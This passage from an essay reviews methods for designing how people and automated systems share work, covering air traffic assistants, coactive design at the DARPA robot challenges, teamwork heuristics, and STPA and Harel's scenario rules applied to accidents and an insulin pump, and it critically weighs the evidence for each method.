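In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) used the six levels to design an assistant for Swedish controllers, who face growing traffic and a predicted staff shortage. The researchers built two versions in a simulator and asked experienced controllers to try them. If the controller didn't respond to a message in time, the assistant took a default action, much like level 6 on the automation scale.

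In one version, the assistant contacted the controller from a neighbouring sector to coordinate a flight close to the border. The controllers thought this would work, although it showed them too much detail about traffic that was not theirs. In the other, the assistant offered to take charge of one flight and resolve its conflicts with three others. The controllers were much more doubtful about this, because any of the other aircraft could request a new route at any time and they didn't know how the assistant would react. They also worried about losing skill if the assistant handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones, a concern Bainbridge raised about automation in general.

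The controllers then helped design a third version for flights from Norway to Poland across Sweden. Ideally, these flights would take a direct route, but at first a restricted area affects where they can turn. A controller may have to keep checking for up to 30 minutes before the direct route becomes available. The assistant would do this checking and report when the route was clear of restricted areas. It would also open the tool for checking conflicts with other aircraft, and the controller would make that check, which would take about ten seconds.

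In the framework, the assistant takes over a level 2 task to reduce the controller's workload, which belongs to level 4. But checking for conflicts with other aircraft is also a level 2 task, and the controllers wanted to keep it, so a task's level did not explain what they were willing to delegate. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the controllers' trust depended on which existing tool the assistant would operate, and that the controllers trusted the restricted-area tool more. Alternatively, the controllers may have been more cautious about safety than about efficiency. The study cannot separate these explanations. It involved only five air traffic experts, two of whom took part in only some of the work, and it didn't measure performance.

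### Is the analysis worth the effort?

Cognitive work analysis can produce five kinds of model for an entire organisation, and Naikar and colleagues call the amount of work involved a sticking point. They carried out extensive analyses to design teams for military aircraft, and found that the final design seemed to depend more on the overall picture than on the details. That suggests a coarser analysis might be enough, though they can't be sure they would have reached the same picture without the details.

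*Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from the European aviation project SafeTeam, went further in this direction. It offers a deliberately simplified method for people with little or no training in human factors, aiming for 80% of the results at 20% of the cost. Users break an existing system's goals into smaller goals and operations, decide how people and automation should share them, and look for risks in the result. Staying close to current tasks saves effort but makes the analysis less independent of existing practice than Rasmussen and Vicente wanted. That is probably sensible for a modest upgrade, but it could carry old habits into the new system if a wildfire team were adopting three new AI tools at once.

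Even the full analysis doesn't produce a definite design. Elix and Naikar describe, in *Designing for Adaptation in Workers’ Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures*, a project to decide who on a P-8A patrol aircraft should operate an uncrewed aircraft released from it. Their map showed that people at the six workstations could fly the uncrewed aircraft and search for targets with its sensor. The two people on the flight deck could use the sensor, and so could the two observers, provided they got suitable displays. The options therefore ranged from training the whole crew to training one or two members.

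Elix and Naikar then compared four crew roles against the six criteria, and each role had drawbacks. The senior tactical commander knew how to use an aircraft tactically, but might lose sight of the wider operation while concentrating on the uncrewed aircraft. Operators of sensors such as radar had the lightest workload, but were the least experienced. The map had helped the designers define the choice, but they still had to weigh the drawbacks. The air force accepted the proposed design for further development.

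Different analysts could weigh them differently, and could also disagree earlier, about how finely to divide the work or which limits apply in every situation. One analyst might treat a regulation as fixed, while another expects the regulator to change it once the software has been shown to work. Naikar and Elix don't report having separate teams analyse the same system, so it is hard to say how similar different teams' maps would be. A related weakness of the joint control framework is that the analyst usually has to infer when controllers made a decision and at what level, even though a camera can record where they look and which buttons they press.

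The best evidence that cognitive work analysis improves performance comes from studies of displays. Designers have used the analysis to create *ecological interfaces*, which show the state of a process and its limits at several levels of abstraction. Naikar and Elix cite controlled experiments in process control, neonatal intensive care, aviation and other fields that together show people can perform better with these displays than with existing ones. The displays rely mainly on work domain analysis, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether mapping the possible actors helps.

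The evidence on team and training design comes from industrial projects. Their developers judged success by whether the client adopted the result, whether the method offered something that conventional ones did not, and whether the work stayed on schedule and within budget. These criteria don't show whether crews performed better. In 2016 Naikar and Elix wrote that they had not fully established the viability of their approach, and in 2023 Naikar and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated its viability for self-organising teams of people and AI. When Lundberg and Johansson published their framework, they had not measured how much effort it takes or tested it in a completed design project.

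A training exercise could test this more directly. Some wildfire teams would work with a fixed allocation and an ordinary contingency plan, while others would use equipment and training based on mapped alternatives. The organisers would cut the drone's link without warning, ground the helicopter a few minutes later, and measure how long each team took to find the fire again and how many crews it sent the wrong way in the meantime.

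## How can people and machines be designed to work together?

Once designers know who could take over a task, they also have to make the handover possible. For example, if a drone tracking the edge of a wildfire fails, an observer in a helicopter can replace it only if the forecasting software accepts positions from the observer as well as the drone. Designers have to decide what the software shows the observer, what information it accepts from them, and how they find out that the drone has stopped working.

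Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out a method for making such decisions, which they developed for robots and their operators. (Matthew Johnson works at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, or IHMC, and is not the Johnson who simulated flight decks.)

### Interdependence before autonomy

Johnson and colleagues start robot design with interdependence, the ways the robot's work and the operator's work depend on each other, and only then decide which abilities the robot needs. Engineers usually try to improve a robot by making it do more by itself.

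A dependence is *hard* if the work can't happen without it. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A dependence is *soft* if help is optional but useful, as when someone warns a colleague to watch their step or mentions running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect, but haven't measured, that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependences.

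Help also creates new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Feigh and Pritchett would call this teamwork, and it is easy to leave out of a plan that only assigns tasks.

To support each other, the parties need three things:

- *Observability*: each can see what matters about the other's state, the task and the surroundings.
- *Predictability*: each behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
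- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does, by commands but also by suggestions or warnings.

These requirements apply to both the person and the machine. An operator may need to see how much charge a robot has left, and the robot may need a signal that the operator has finished checking something. But an operator who sees every sensor reading can miss the important one. Designers only need to meet each requirement well enough to support the kinds of help they have chosen to build in.

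A robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001 shows that a simple design can let people and machines work together. When the robot's software could not determine whether an obstacle was passable, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. The picture let the operator see the obstacle, the answer directed the robot, and the operator could count on the robot to ask. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

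### A table for opening a valve

Suppose a robot has to open a valve in a damaged chemical plant while its operator sits in a distant control room, and signals take half a second to arrive. A contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a valve-turning task for robots. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for this task that lets a team of operators work with the robot over an unreliable link. The chemical-plant robot and the ratings below are invented, but the method is what Johnson and colleagues call *interdependence analysis*.

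The designer first lists the subtasks and the abilities each one requires, then the possible ways to share the work. In this case, the robot could do a subtask with the operator's help, or the operator could do it by steering the robot's limbs, with help from the robot's software. The designer then uses four colours to rate both the robot and the operator in two roles, doing the subtask and helping with it.

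| Colour | For the party doing the subtask | For the party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

For the valve, the result might look like this:

| Subtask | Robot performs | Operator helps | Operator performs | Robot helps |
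|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the right valve | Orange: detects wheels, but not which one to turn | Orange: picks the wheel | Green: recognises it on video | Green: marks every wheel, which saves time |
| Keep balance while walking | Green | Red: the delay is too long | Red: the delay is too long | Red |
| Place the hand on the wheel | Yellow: sometimes misses | Yellow: corrects the position | Yellow: misjudges distance on a screen | Yellow: shows where the arm can reach |
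| Check the grip | Red: has no suitable sensor | Red | Orange: the hand hides the wheel from the camera | Orange: sends data for a view from another side |
| Turn the wheel | Yellow: may slip without detecting it | Yellow: watches for slipping | Yellow: is slow and clumsy because of the delay | Yellow: limits the force |
| Confirm that the valve is open | Red: cannot measure the flow | Red | Green: reads a gauge in the control room | Green: counts the turns, so the operator knows when to look |

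The designer can now look for places where one party's failure stops the work. Nobody can help the robot keep its balance, so its walking has to be reliable. Johnson and colleagues concluded the same about their own robot and put a lot of effort into its walking software. Checking the grip needs both parties, because only the operator can judge it, using a view that only the robot can supply. A broken link between them would stop the work there, so the designer must decide in advance what the robot does when its hand is on the wheel and nobody is watching.

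Placing the hand is less likely to fail because either the robot or the operator can do it. If the robot succeeds 80% of the time, the operator succeeds 70% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed in 94% of cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.3). The gain is smaller if both fail for the same reason, such as smoke in front of the wheel. There is no gain if nobody notices that the first attempt failed, so the grip check is more important than it looks.

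The last step is to turn the chosen arrangement into requirements for the interface. The operator needs a view from another side to check the grip (observability). The robot must stop after every grasp and wait (predictability), and the operator needs commands to continue, adjust or let go (directability). The robot's software must also distinguish between an operator who has approved the grip and one who has not replied. Fong's robot could reasonably carry on without an answer about a rock, but this robot should not move without one, because the valve might release chemicals.

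The colours show whether someone is able to do a task, but not whether they are authorised to do it. The operator may be able to pick the right valve, but the plant's rules might require a supervisor to approve the choice. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader checklist that can help. It sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research into six categories: sharing information, control and coordination, communication and decision support, safety, monitoring the team's performance, and the team's capabilities and authority. These categories would prompt designers to consider how to detect a tired operator and who may overrule whom, which the valve table does not yet cover. The categories also fitted 412 of 448 requirements (92%) from a second collection, so they cover most of the requirements people have written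 down, although a robot that meets a requirement in every category could still be unsafe.

### Can a robot contest test the method?

In 2013 DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose to a tap, and drive a car. Twenty-six teams qualified, and each had five runs at every task. The IHMC team, which included Johnson and had based its system on coactive design, won with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39.

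DARPA penalised heavy use of the data link to encourage teams to build more autonomous robots. The IHMC team accepted the penalty so that its operator could stay involved. It also decided not to write software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that at a glance. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot's software used the virtual hose's position to plan the approach. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one in the video, and the operator dragged it back. The operator made 34 such corrections in the five hose runs.

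The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful one as a script and playing it back. This failed many times, because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each action, but any mistake still meant abandoning the script and making a new one. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip steps. The team used about 50 scripts in the hose runs, and half of them needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

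These runs also give a reason not to judge a feature by how often people use it. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, which was much easier than controlling each joint. But according to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five runs without the joint controls, which a designer might have removed as clutter.

The win doesn't prove that coactive design works, because the teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, and no team built the same robot system without the method. The runner-up fell 12 times, as often as the winner, so steadier walking doesn't obviously explain the 13-point gap, but many other differences could. Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented the same features without coactive design. The recoveries are better evidence than the score because they show that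 keeping several ways of doing a task helped when the first one failed. They don't show whether the team needed the method's coloured table to think of keeping those alternatives.

The later rounds give the general idea some more support. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, report that the team came first or second in all three phases, finishing second in the finals. According to The Robot Report, IHMC's operator could take control when the robot got stuck, and the third-placed team, from Carnegie Mellon University, worked in a similar way. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, compared the teams' methods with their results. Better performance was associated with a combination of features, including a balance between what the operator and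 the robot each did, and displays that merged data from several sensors and could change viewpoint. These are correlations, and they concern the systems the teams built, not how the teams designed them.

### Reusing an arrangement

Filling in a table for every new task is slow, and many tasks need similar arrangements. A *team design pattern* is a reusable diagram of who does what and when. A pattern for the valve task might have three panels. In the first, the robot grips the wheel while the operator does other work. In the second, the robot waits while the operator inspects the grip. In the third, either the robot turns the wheel, or the operator corrects the robot's hand and the team returns to the second panel. Arrows between the panels show what triggers each change.

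The same diagram would nearly fit the assistant that Swedish air traffic controllers helped to design. That assistant watches for a direct route to become available, then leaves the controller to check for conflicts. A designer who recognised the similarity could start from the robot team's experience. The pattern's description should also include its drawbacks. This pattern needs an operator who is free at the second panel, so it is a poor choice when someone must act within a second or when one operator looks after ten robots.

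Arrangements that look alike on paper can work very differently. A pattern's success with one operator and one robot is little evidence that it will work for three people and a robot who all talk to each other. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes teams by characteristics taken from psychology, which would make useful labels for patterns. These include whether members take turns or all work at once, whether they could swap jobs, who leads, and whether information passes through one member or flows freely.

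### Finding out what nobody listed

Tables and diagrams contain only what somebody thought to put in them. The PRODEC method tries to find the rest by having operators use early versions of a machine in a simulator. The name combines "procedural", for the steps by which experts do a job, and "declarative", for the functions and resources that the people and machines contribute. *The machine as a partner* sets out a cycle of seven steps:

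1. Analyse the tasks, starting from operators' accounts of their work.
2. Identify the functions that people and machines need, and how to organise them.
3. Build a prototype.
4. Have operators use it in realistic simulations.
5. Observe what they actually do.
6. Correct the task analysis.
7. Return to the second step, unless the results are good enough.

The main example is a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. The developers used pilots' accounts to identify three continuous processes, such as flying the aircraft, and eight occasional ones, such as avoiding threats from the ground. They derived 21 functions from these and divided the work between pilot and assistant. Three pilots then took part in each of five rounds of simulated missions, which grew harder as the developers improved the assistant. People secretly played some of the roles that pilots reached by voice, a technique called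 *Wizard of Oz* that lets designers test a function before building it.

After the first round, the developers realised that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, so they added these to the next version. Pilots trusted the reminders on easy missions, but their trust fell sharply on difficult missions that took up most of their attention. A trial with only easy missions would have missed this drop. The developers responded by adding a running estimate of the pilot's workload to the final version.

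These discoveries are a good argument for repeated simulation, but they don't show that PRODEC finds more than another method would. Each round had three pilots, so the assistant may also have come to suit those pilots' habits. The article describes the study as essentially methodological and the method as unfinished. It also discusses raising trust, which needs some care because a pilot may be right to trust an assistant less in a difficult mission.

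Designers can also ask operators what they want, which takes less effort. Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering*, held workshops with operators and experts from aviation, electricity, railways and telecommunications to design one assistant for all four. The team first had to agree on basic vocabulary, because what one company called a failure was a constraint or an incident at another. In the resulting design, the assistant makes recommendations only when the operator asks, and the operator can always choose a different solution. Workshops are good for settling preferences like these, but they are less likely to reveal that a design lacks an altitude reminder, because pilots may not know they need one until they are busy. The team had not yet evaluated the final prototype with users.

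### Fourteen heuristics for joint activity

Many design teams don't have a simulator or access to pilots, but they can still check a design against a list. Jalaeian and colleagues wrote fourteen heuristics for this purpose, grouped under five functions that a team of people and machines has to perform.

| Function | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | 1. Make signals easy to notice and tell apart. 2. Arrange data so that events form recognisable patterns. |
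| Making sense of them | 3. Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the situation. 4. Show data in context. |
| Adapting | 5. Interrupt and influence people no more than necessary. 6. Defer to people. 7. Let people increase or reduce their involvement. |
| Shifting perspective | 8. Show the big picture and the details together. 9. Make it easy to move between views. |
| Coordinating | 10. Explain how the machine generally reaches its outputs. 11. Explain the current output. 12. Make modes and mode changes clear. 13. Make the machine's behaviour predictable. 14. Reveal when the machine's picture of the world is wrong. |

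The fifth heuristic comes with a scale of assertiveness. From least to most assertive, the machine can show nothing, display data neutrally, highlight some of it, recommend something, interrupt until the user responds, block further work until the user meets some condition, or take over. Jalaeian and colleagues count any software that filters data or draws inferences as at least moderately assertive, however quietly it presents the result. The prediction that misled nurses in Morey and Rayo's experiment would qualify, even though every nurse was free to ignore it. A designer should therefore ask how much damage a wrong message would do before deciding how forcefully to deliver it. This advice can conflict with the first heuristic, because a signal that is easy to notice is also harder to ignore.

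The seventh heuristic concerns workload as well as controls. An override button is of little use to someone whose other duties leave them no time to intervene. To satisfy it, a hospital might have to give a nurse fewer patients.

The fourteenth is the most demanding, because a machine often can't detect its own mistake. If mud covers a self-driving car's sensors, its software may register obstacles on a clear road. A warning light won't help if the same faulty software controls it. The display has to show the machine's interpretation beside independent evidence so that a person can spot the mismatch. IHMC's virtual hose did this well, because the operator could see it drift away from the real hose when the robot's position estimate was wrong, without the software having to detect the error.

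Thirteen practitioners tried out the heuristics by scoring each technology from 1 (clearly violates the heuristic) to 5 (clearly applies it) and explaining their scores. Nobody counted accidents in these trials, and a machine could score 5 on all fourteen heuristics and still cause them. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of how well the heuristics work in practice.

### Is the machine a teammate?

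Johnson and colleagues want robots to be less like tools and more like teammates, while Shneiderman prefers powerful tools. Both want machines whose behaviour people can anticipate and direct, so their disagreement is partly about terminology.

The word "teammate" adds something, because a good colleague volunteers information, whereas a tool only has to respond properly when someone uses it. Designers who think of a robot as a teammate are more likely to ask whether it should report that it is running late or can detect that the operator is busy. These are soft dependences, which a list of required functions easily misses. Someone designing a tool could also think of them, as the inventor of the fuel warning light did.

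People expect much more of a colleague than coactive design's three requirements of observability, predictability and directability. A colleague usually understands why a job matters, notices when somebody is struggling, and can be blamed for carelessness. A robot can meet the three requirements without any of these qualities. Someone who hears it described as a teammate may assume that it will look out for them, and so check it less carefully.

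Researchers don't use the word "team" consistently either. Hughes and Habli classified 54 experiments on "human-AI teams" and found five main types with little in common. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, an AI made a recommendation and one person made the decision, such as which breed of dog was in a photograph. Many people would call this decision support. In the next largest group, with 11, at least three members worked closely together. One such team had an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight. Across all 54 experiments, the AI advised people in 32 and managed them in only two. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type carry over to another, and note that existing definitions don't make clear when an AI stops being a tool.

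*The machine as a partner* proposes a compromise, which is to call AI a "partner" rather than a "teammate". It defines a teammate as a member of the team and a partner as an associate who shares an activity with the team. The distinction is hard to maintain, and the article itself calls autonomous systems teammates in one place.

The contest results can't settle the dispute, since IHMC's robot would have scored the same whether or not people called it a teammate. The word seems useful in a design meeting because it prompts good questions, but risky in a training manual, where writers can use it instead of answering those questions. An operator who thinks of the valve robot as a teammate might expect a warning if its hand slips on the wheel. This robot can't detect slipping, so the manual should state plainly that the operator has to watch for it.

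## Can coordination between operator and machine be enforced by design?

A manual that tells an operator to watch for a slipping robot hand leaves the operator to prevent the accident. Some safety engineers would rather design the system so that dangerous situations can't arise, or so that the machine detects them and stops. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a widely used method for working out what such a design must prevent. Avi Harel, who regards most mode errors as failures of coordination, wants machines to check while running that all their parts are set up for the same task.

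### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, as operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react with the catalyst, producing gas that raised the pressure. When the liquid level in a connected vessel got too high, an automatic system closed the line to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators, who had no training in starting up the plant, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

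Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that the protection system and the pressure relief valves worked as designed, so an engineer who looked only for parts that might fail would have had little reason to worry about them. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while its behaviour stays within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and accidents happen when those constraints are not adequately enforced, which can still be because a part broke.

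Her model consists of loops in which a controller, either a person or software, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller chooses commands using a *process model*, a picture of the process's current state. At Moerdijk, the operators believed the reactor was slow to warm up. The plant had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and its displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising, so nothing corrected their process model.

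Software can go wrong in the same way. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs sent false signals as they unfolded. The software registered these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. In both cases, the controller acted reasonably given an incorrect model of the situation, as in a mode error.

### Leveson's method, applied to an insulin pump

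Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which an infusion pump can illustrate. Martin's *Modelling a Guardrail for an AI Control System Using CSP* describes PEPPER, an AI system that recommends insulin doses to people with type 1 diabetes, using readings from a glucose sensor and an activity monitor. Suppose a hospital wants to go further and let an AI controller set the pump's dose by itself. Patients report their meals on a screen, and a nurse can change the blood sugar target or stop the pump.

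The analyst defines the losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, in this case the injury or death of a patient. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two obvious hazards with the pump are that the patient gets more insulin than they need or gets less. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing causes such as "sensor failure" at this point, because analysts who start with a few familiar causes tend to overlook others. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, for example that the patient must not get more insulin than they need. Another constraint applies if the first one fails, for instance that staff must detect an overdose in time to treat it.

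The analyst draws the control structure, showing who commands whom and what information comes back. The nurse sends the controller a target, the controller sends the pump a dose, and the sensor sends the controller a glucose reading. The drawing may already show a gap. For example, the nurse may be able to stop the pump but not see what it has delivered in the past hour.

Leveson and Thomas use the word "control" only for purposeful commands. By their definition, the sepsis alert at St. Rose hospital was feedback, even though it triggered a treatment. They say these labels matter less than they might seem to, because the analysis covers missing or misleading feedback as well as bad commands.

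**Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example for the command "deliver insulin" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | It delivers nothing while blood sugar is high and rising |
| The controller gives the command | It delivers a mealtime dose to a patient who hasn't eaten |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It delivers the mealtime dose when blood sugar is already falling again |
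| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps delivering at a raised rate after blood sugar has returned to the target |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because delivering insulin can be safe or unsafe depending on them. Analysts also list an action even when a safeguard already exists, because a nurse might notice the patient's low blood sugar in time but might also be busy with someone else.

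The next step is to work out how each dosing error could happen. A patient might tell the insulin controller that lunch has arrived, then be taken for a scan before eating. The sensor, pump and software all work, but the controller's process model now includes a meal that never took place. A nurse might also inject insulin by hand without the controller having a record of it. Or the controller might choose the right dose, but a blocked tube might stop it from reaching the patient. These scenarios lead to more specific constraints. For example, the controller must not deliver a full mealtime dose until somebody confirms that the patient has started eating. The hospital then has to decide who has the authority to confirm this.

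An AI controller adds further causes of unsafe control actions. It might choose poor doses for a kind of patient who was rare in its training data, and engineers can't find that flaw by reading the code. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to machine learning and applies it to a company's development process as well as to the running system. For the pump, an analyst could treat releasing a new version as a control action. Releasing it before anyone has tested it on children would then count as unsafe, just as a badly timed dose would.

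### Making the scenario explicit

STPA produces constraints, but engineers still have to build something that enforces them. Harel thinks engineers also need protection against situations that no analyst foresaw, so he proposes an extension of STPA called *system-theoretic process design*. It builds on his earlier work on operational design, which he and Zonnenshain based on Leveson's idea that a system should control its own behaviour.

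Harel's central concept is the *operating scenario*, the task the system is supposed to be doing in the current conditions. With many machines, only the operator knows which scenario applies. Harel proposes storing it as a variable that every part of the system can read, and specifying which modes each part may be in during each scenario.

His simplest example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in a series of accidents between 1985 and 1987. As Harel describes it, the machine had two scenarios:

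| Scenario | Tray | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray treatment | In | High |
| Electron-beam treatment | Out | Low |

The tray and the beam each have two settings, which makes four combinations, and the scenarios permit two of them. The accidents happened with the tray out and the beam on high. In Harel's account, the settings could change quickly and independently, so for a short time the software, the hardware and the operator's intention didn't match. He proposes that the machine enter a safe mode during every change of scenario, send each part its new setting, and resume only when all of them have confirmed it. The beam would stay off until the tray was in the right place.

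In the friendly-fire accident at Kandahar, by Harel's account, a GPS unit gave its own position instead of the target's after a battery change. Harel, in *Operation Design in Fifth Industrial Revolution Systems*, turns the lesson into a rule with three variables. The GPS unit is in navigation or target mode, the weapon is safe or armed, and the target is friendly or hostile. The rule is:

*weapon armed* implies (*target mode* and *hostile target*).

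The three binary variables make eight combinations. The weapon is armed in four of them, and the rule allows only one of those four. When the battery change puts the unit in navigation mode, the system removes the option to arm the weapon, whereas an ordinary warning appears after somebody has chosen a dangerous action. If the rule is broken anyway, the system enters a recovery mode that accepts only recovery commands.

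The rule is clear, but it might not have prevented the accident. It works only if the weapon system can read the GPS unit's mode, which the system can't do when a soldier reads out the coordinates by radio. Somebody could also switch the unit back to target mode without re-entering the target. Then only the condition that the target be hostile would prevent the strike, and a system that could reliably recognise its own side's position would hardly need the condition about modes. A smaller change might help as much, such as a GPS unit that shows no target coordinates after a battery change until someone enters them again.

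For situations that don't fit any scenario, Harel wants the system to enter a safe mode that permits only cautious actions. He thinks large language models could suggest missing scenarios to designers or help operators interpret an anomaly, but he would not give them authority over the system, because they can produce convincing explanations that are wrong.

### How much complexity does this remove?

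Harel claims that scenarios reduce the complexity of the rules from exponential to linear. Suppose a machine has ten units with three modes each. The number of possible combinations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

If the designers define eight scenarios and give each unit one permitted mode in each scenario, they have to make

8 × 10 = 80

assignments. An eleventh unit would triple the number of combinations to 177,147 but add only eight assignments, for a total of 88. A team can review a table with 80 entries in an afternoon, and nobody can review 59,049 combinations by hand.

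But the table is small because the designers have decided that eight scenarios are enough. If the eight permitted combinations are all different, the other 59,041 count as exceptions. Some of these will be dangerous and some may be good ways of doing a job that nobody thought to list, but the calculation can't show which are which.

The machine must also recognise the scenario correctly. If it selects the wrong one, all ten units can match that scenario and each other, so a check for mismatches finds nothing. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident of this kind involving thrust reversers, which slow a plane on the runway and are locked so that pilots cannot use them in flight. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, and the software did not detect that the plane had landed. The pilots could not activate the reversers, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in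 2012, a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that its reversers also stayed locked, which in Harel's terms was the correct mode for a plane in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power, which accelerated the plane until it hit a highway embankment.

Changes of scenario also add to the work. Eight scenarios allow 56 changes from one to another (8 × 7). If all ten units must switch and do so independently, the machine could pass through any of 1,022 mixtures of old and new settings (2¹⁰ − 2). Harel intends his safe mode for this transition, though he acknowledges that keeping the units synchronised can cause delays.

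A safe mode also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. Stopping the insulin pump protects a patient whose blood sugar is low, but a long enough stop harms one whose blood sugar is high. A plane can't stop in flight. At Moerdijk, closing the line to the flare was a protective action, but it helped cause the explosion.

Harel's figures are also a weaker argument against STPA than he suggests. He says there are too many possible states to analyse exhaustively, but Leveson and Thomas don't ask analysts to go through every state. Analysts start from a few hazards and look for circumstances in which a command would cause one. Harel is right that they can't be sure of finding them all, but his own designers can't be sure of listing every scenario either. Diemert and Weber (2023), by contrast, consider STPA well suited to systems that change their behaviour during operation, and they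 extend the analysis that engineers do at the design stage.

### How good is the evidence?

There is some evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss, although much of it comes from people who helped develop or promote STPA. In 2018 Leveson wrote in the handbook that in every evaluation so far, STPA had found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. By 2026 she was more cautious about comparisons with HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry, in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow" in a pipe. She wrote that very few of these comparisons were scientific and that many used simple examples or people with little experience of STPA.

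The comparison she considers best concerned a fertiliser plant. Expert HAZOP reviewers examined its carbon dioxide removal system before the plant opened, and their review led to 436 actions. They missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another part of the plant shut down, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA using only information from before the plant opened, without knowing about the fire. They identified the problem with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant and one incident, so it can't show how often either method misses something. John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, also seems to have co-written the study.

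The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a broader evaluation, which Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. About 20 FAA experts took part, along with others from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency. They learned STPA, applied it to real aircraft systems and found flaws that independent teams using standard methods had missed. Most also believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

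The flaws they found are better evidence than their opinion on the 737 MAX, because by then it was widely known what had gone wrong with that aircraft. Thomas is again an author, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. The participants had expert guidance and didn't try STPA on a full certification project. The report warns that teams typically need a facilitator, and learning to be one usually takes years of experience. A hospital that analysed its own pump with only the handbook might do much worse.

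Standards bodies have widely adopted STPA. A list from MIT (2024) includes standards and guidance for cars, aircraft security, defence and nuclear power. ISO 21448, a standard for automated vehicles, suggests using STPA, although Ahlbrecht argues in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* that the method needs new terms and extra steps to fit the standard. This adoption suggests that engineers find STPA usable, but it is not evidence that STPA has reduced accidents.

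Opinions differ on how well it deals with people. The experts in the FAA project thought it integrated human factors better than current safety assessments do. Thron objects that safety analysis often treats human actions as simplified elements of a control structure. Both may be right. An analyst can easily write "the nurse doesn't stop the pump" in a table without learning why, for example that the nurse had eleven other patients.

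Harel's approach has much less support. It is conceptual, largely the work of one author, and based on past accidents. Nobody else seems to have tested it. Harel says that it still needs formal definition and empirical validation, and describes its usability benefits as hypotheses.

The accidents also had causes that Harel's rules don't cover. He notes that investigators of the Therac-25 found nearly a dozen engineering problems, but his two-row table omits most of them. In another of his cases, Air France flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, and he says his framework doesn't solve the problem of defective sensors. The details of the cases also need checking, because his source for them is his own website. He dates two Israeli training accidents to 1990 and 1992 in slides from 2025, but to 1988 and 1990 in the 2026 paper.

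A fairer test could be modelled on the fertiliser study. Researchers could take a machine whose flaws were discovered in use, hide those flaws from a design team, and ask the team to write scenarios and permitted modes for it. They could then count how many of the known accidents these rules would have blocked. They should also count how often the rules would have stopped operators from doing something they needed to do.

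### When people need to break the rules

That second count matters most to researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how people and organisations cope with situations that nobody planned for. They object that rules describe the work as designers imagined it, while safety often depends on people who notice that a rule doesn't fit and depart from it. The fire department that Naikar and Elix describe normally prohibits attacking a fire from opposite sides, but its crews once made this their main tactic. Equipment that permitted only approved tactics would have prevented this. At Moerdijk, the operators' written instructions were wrong and incomplete, and following them contributed to the explosion.

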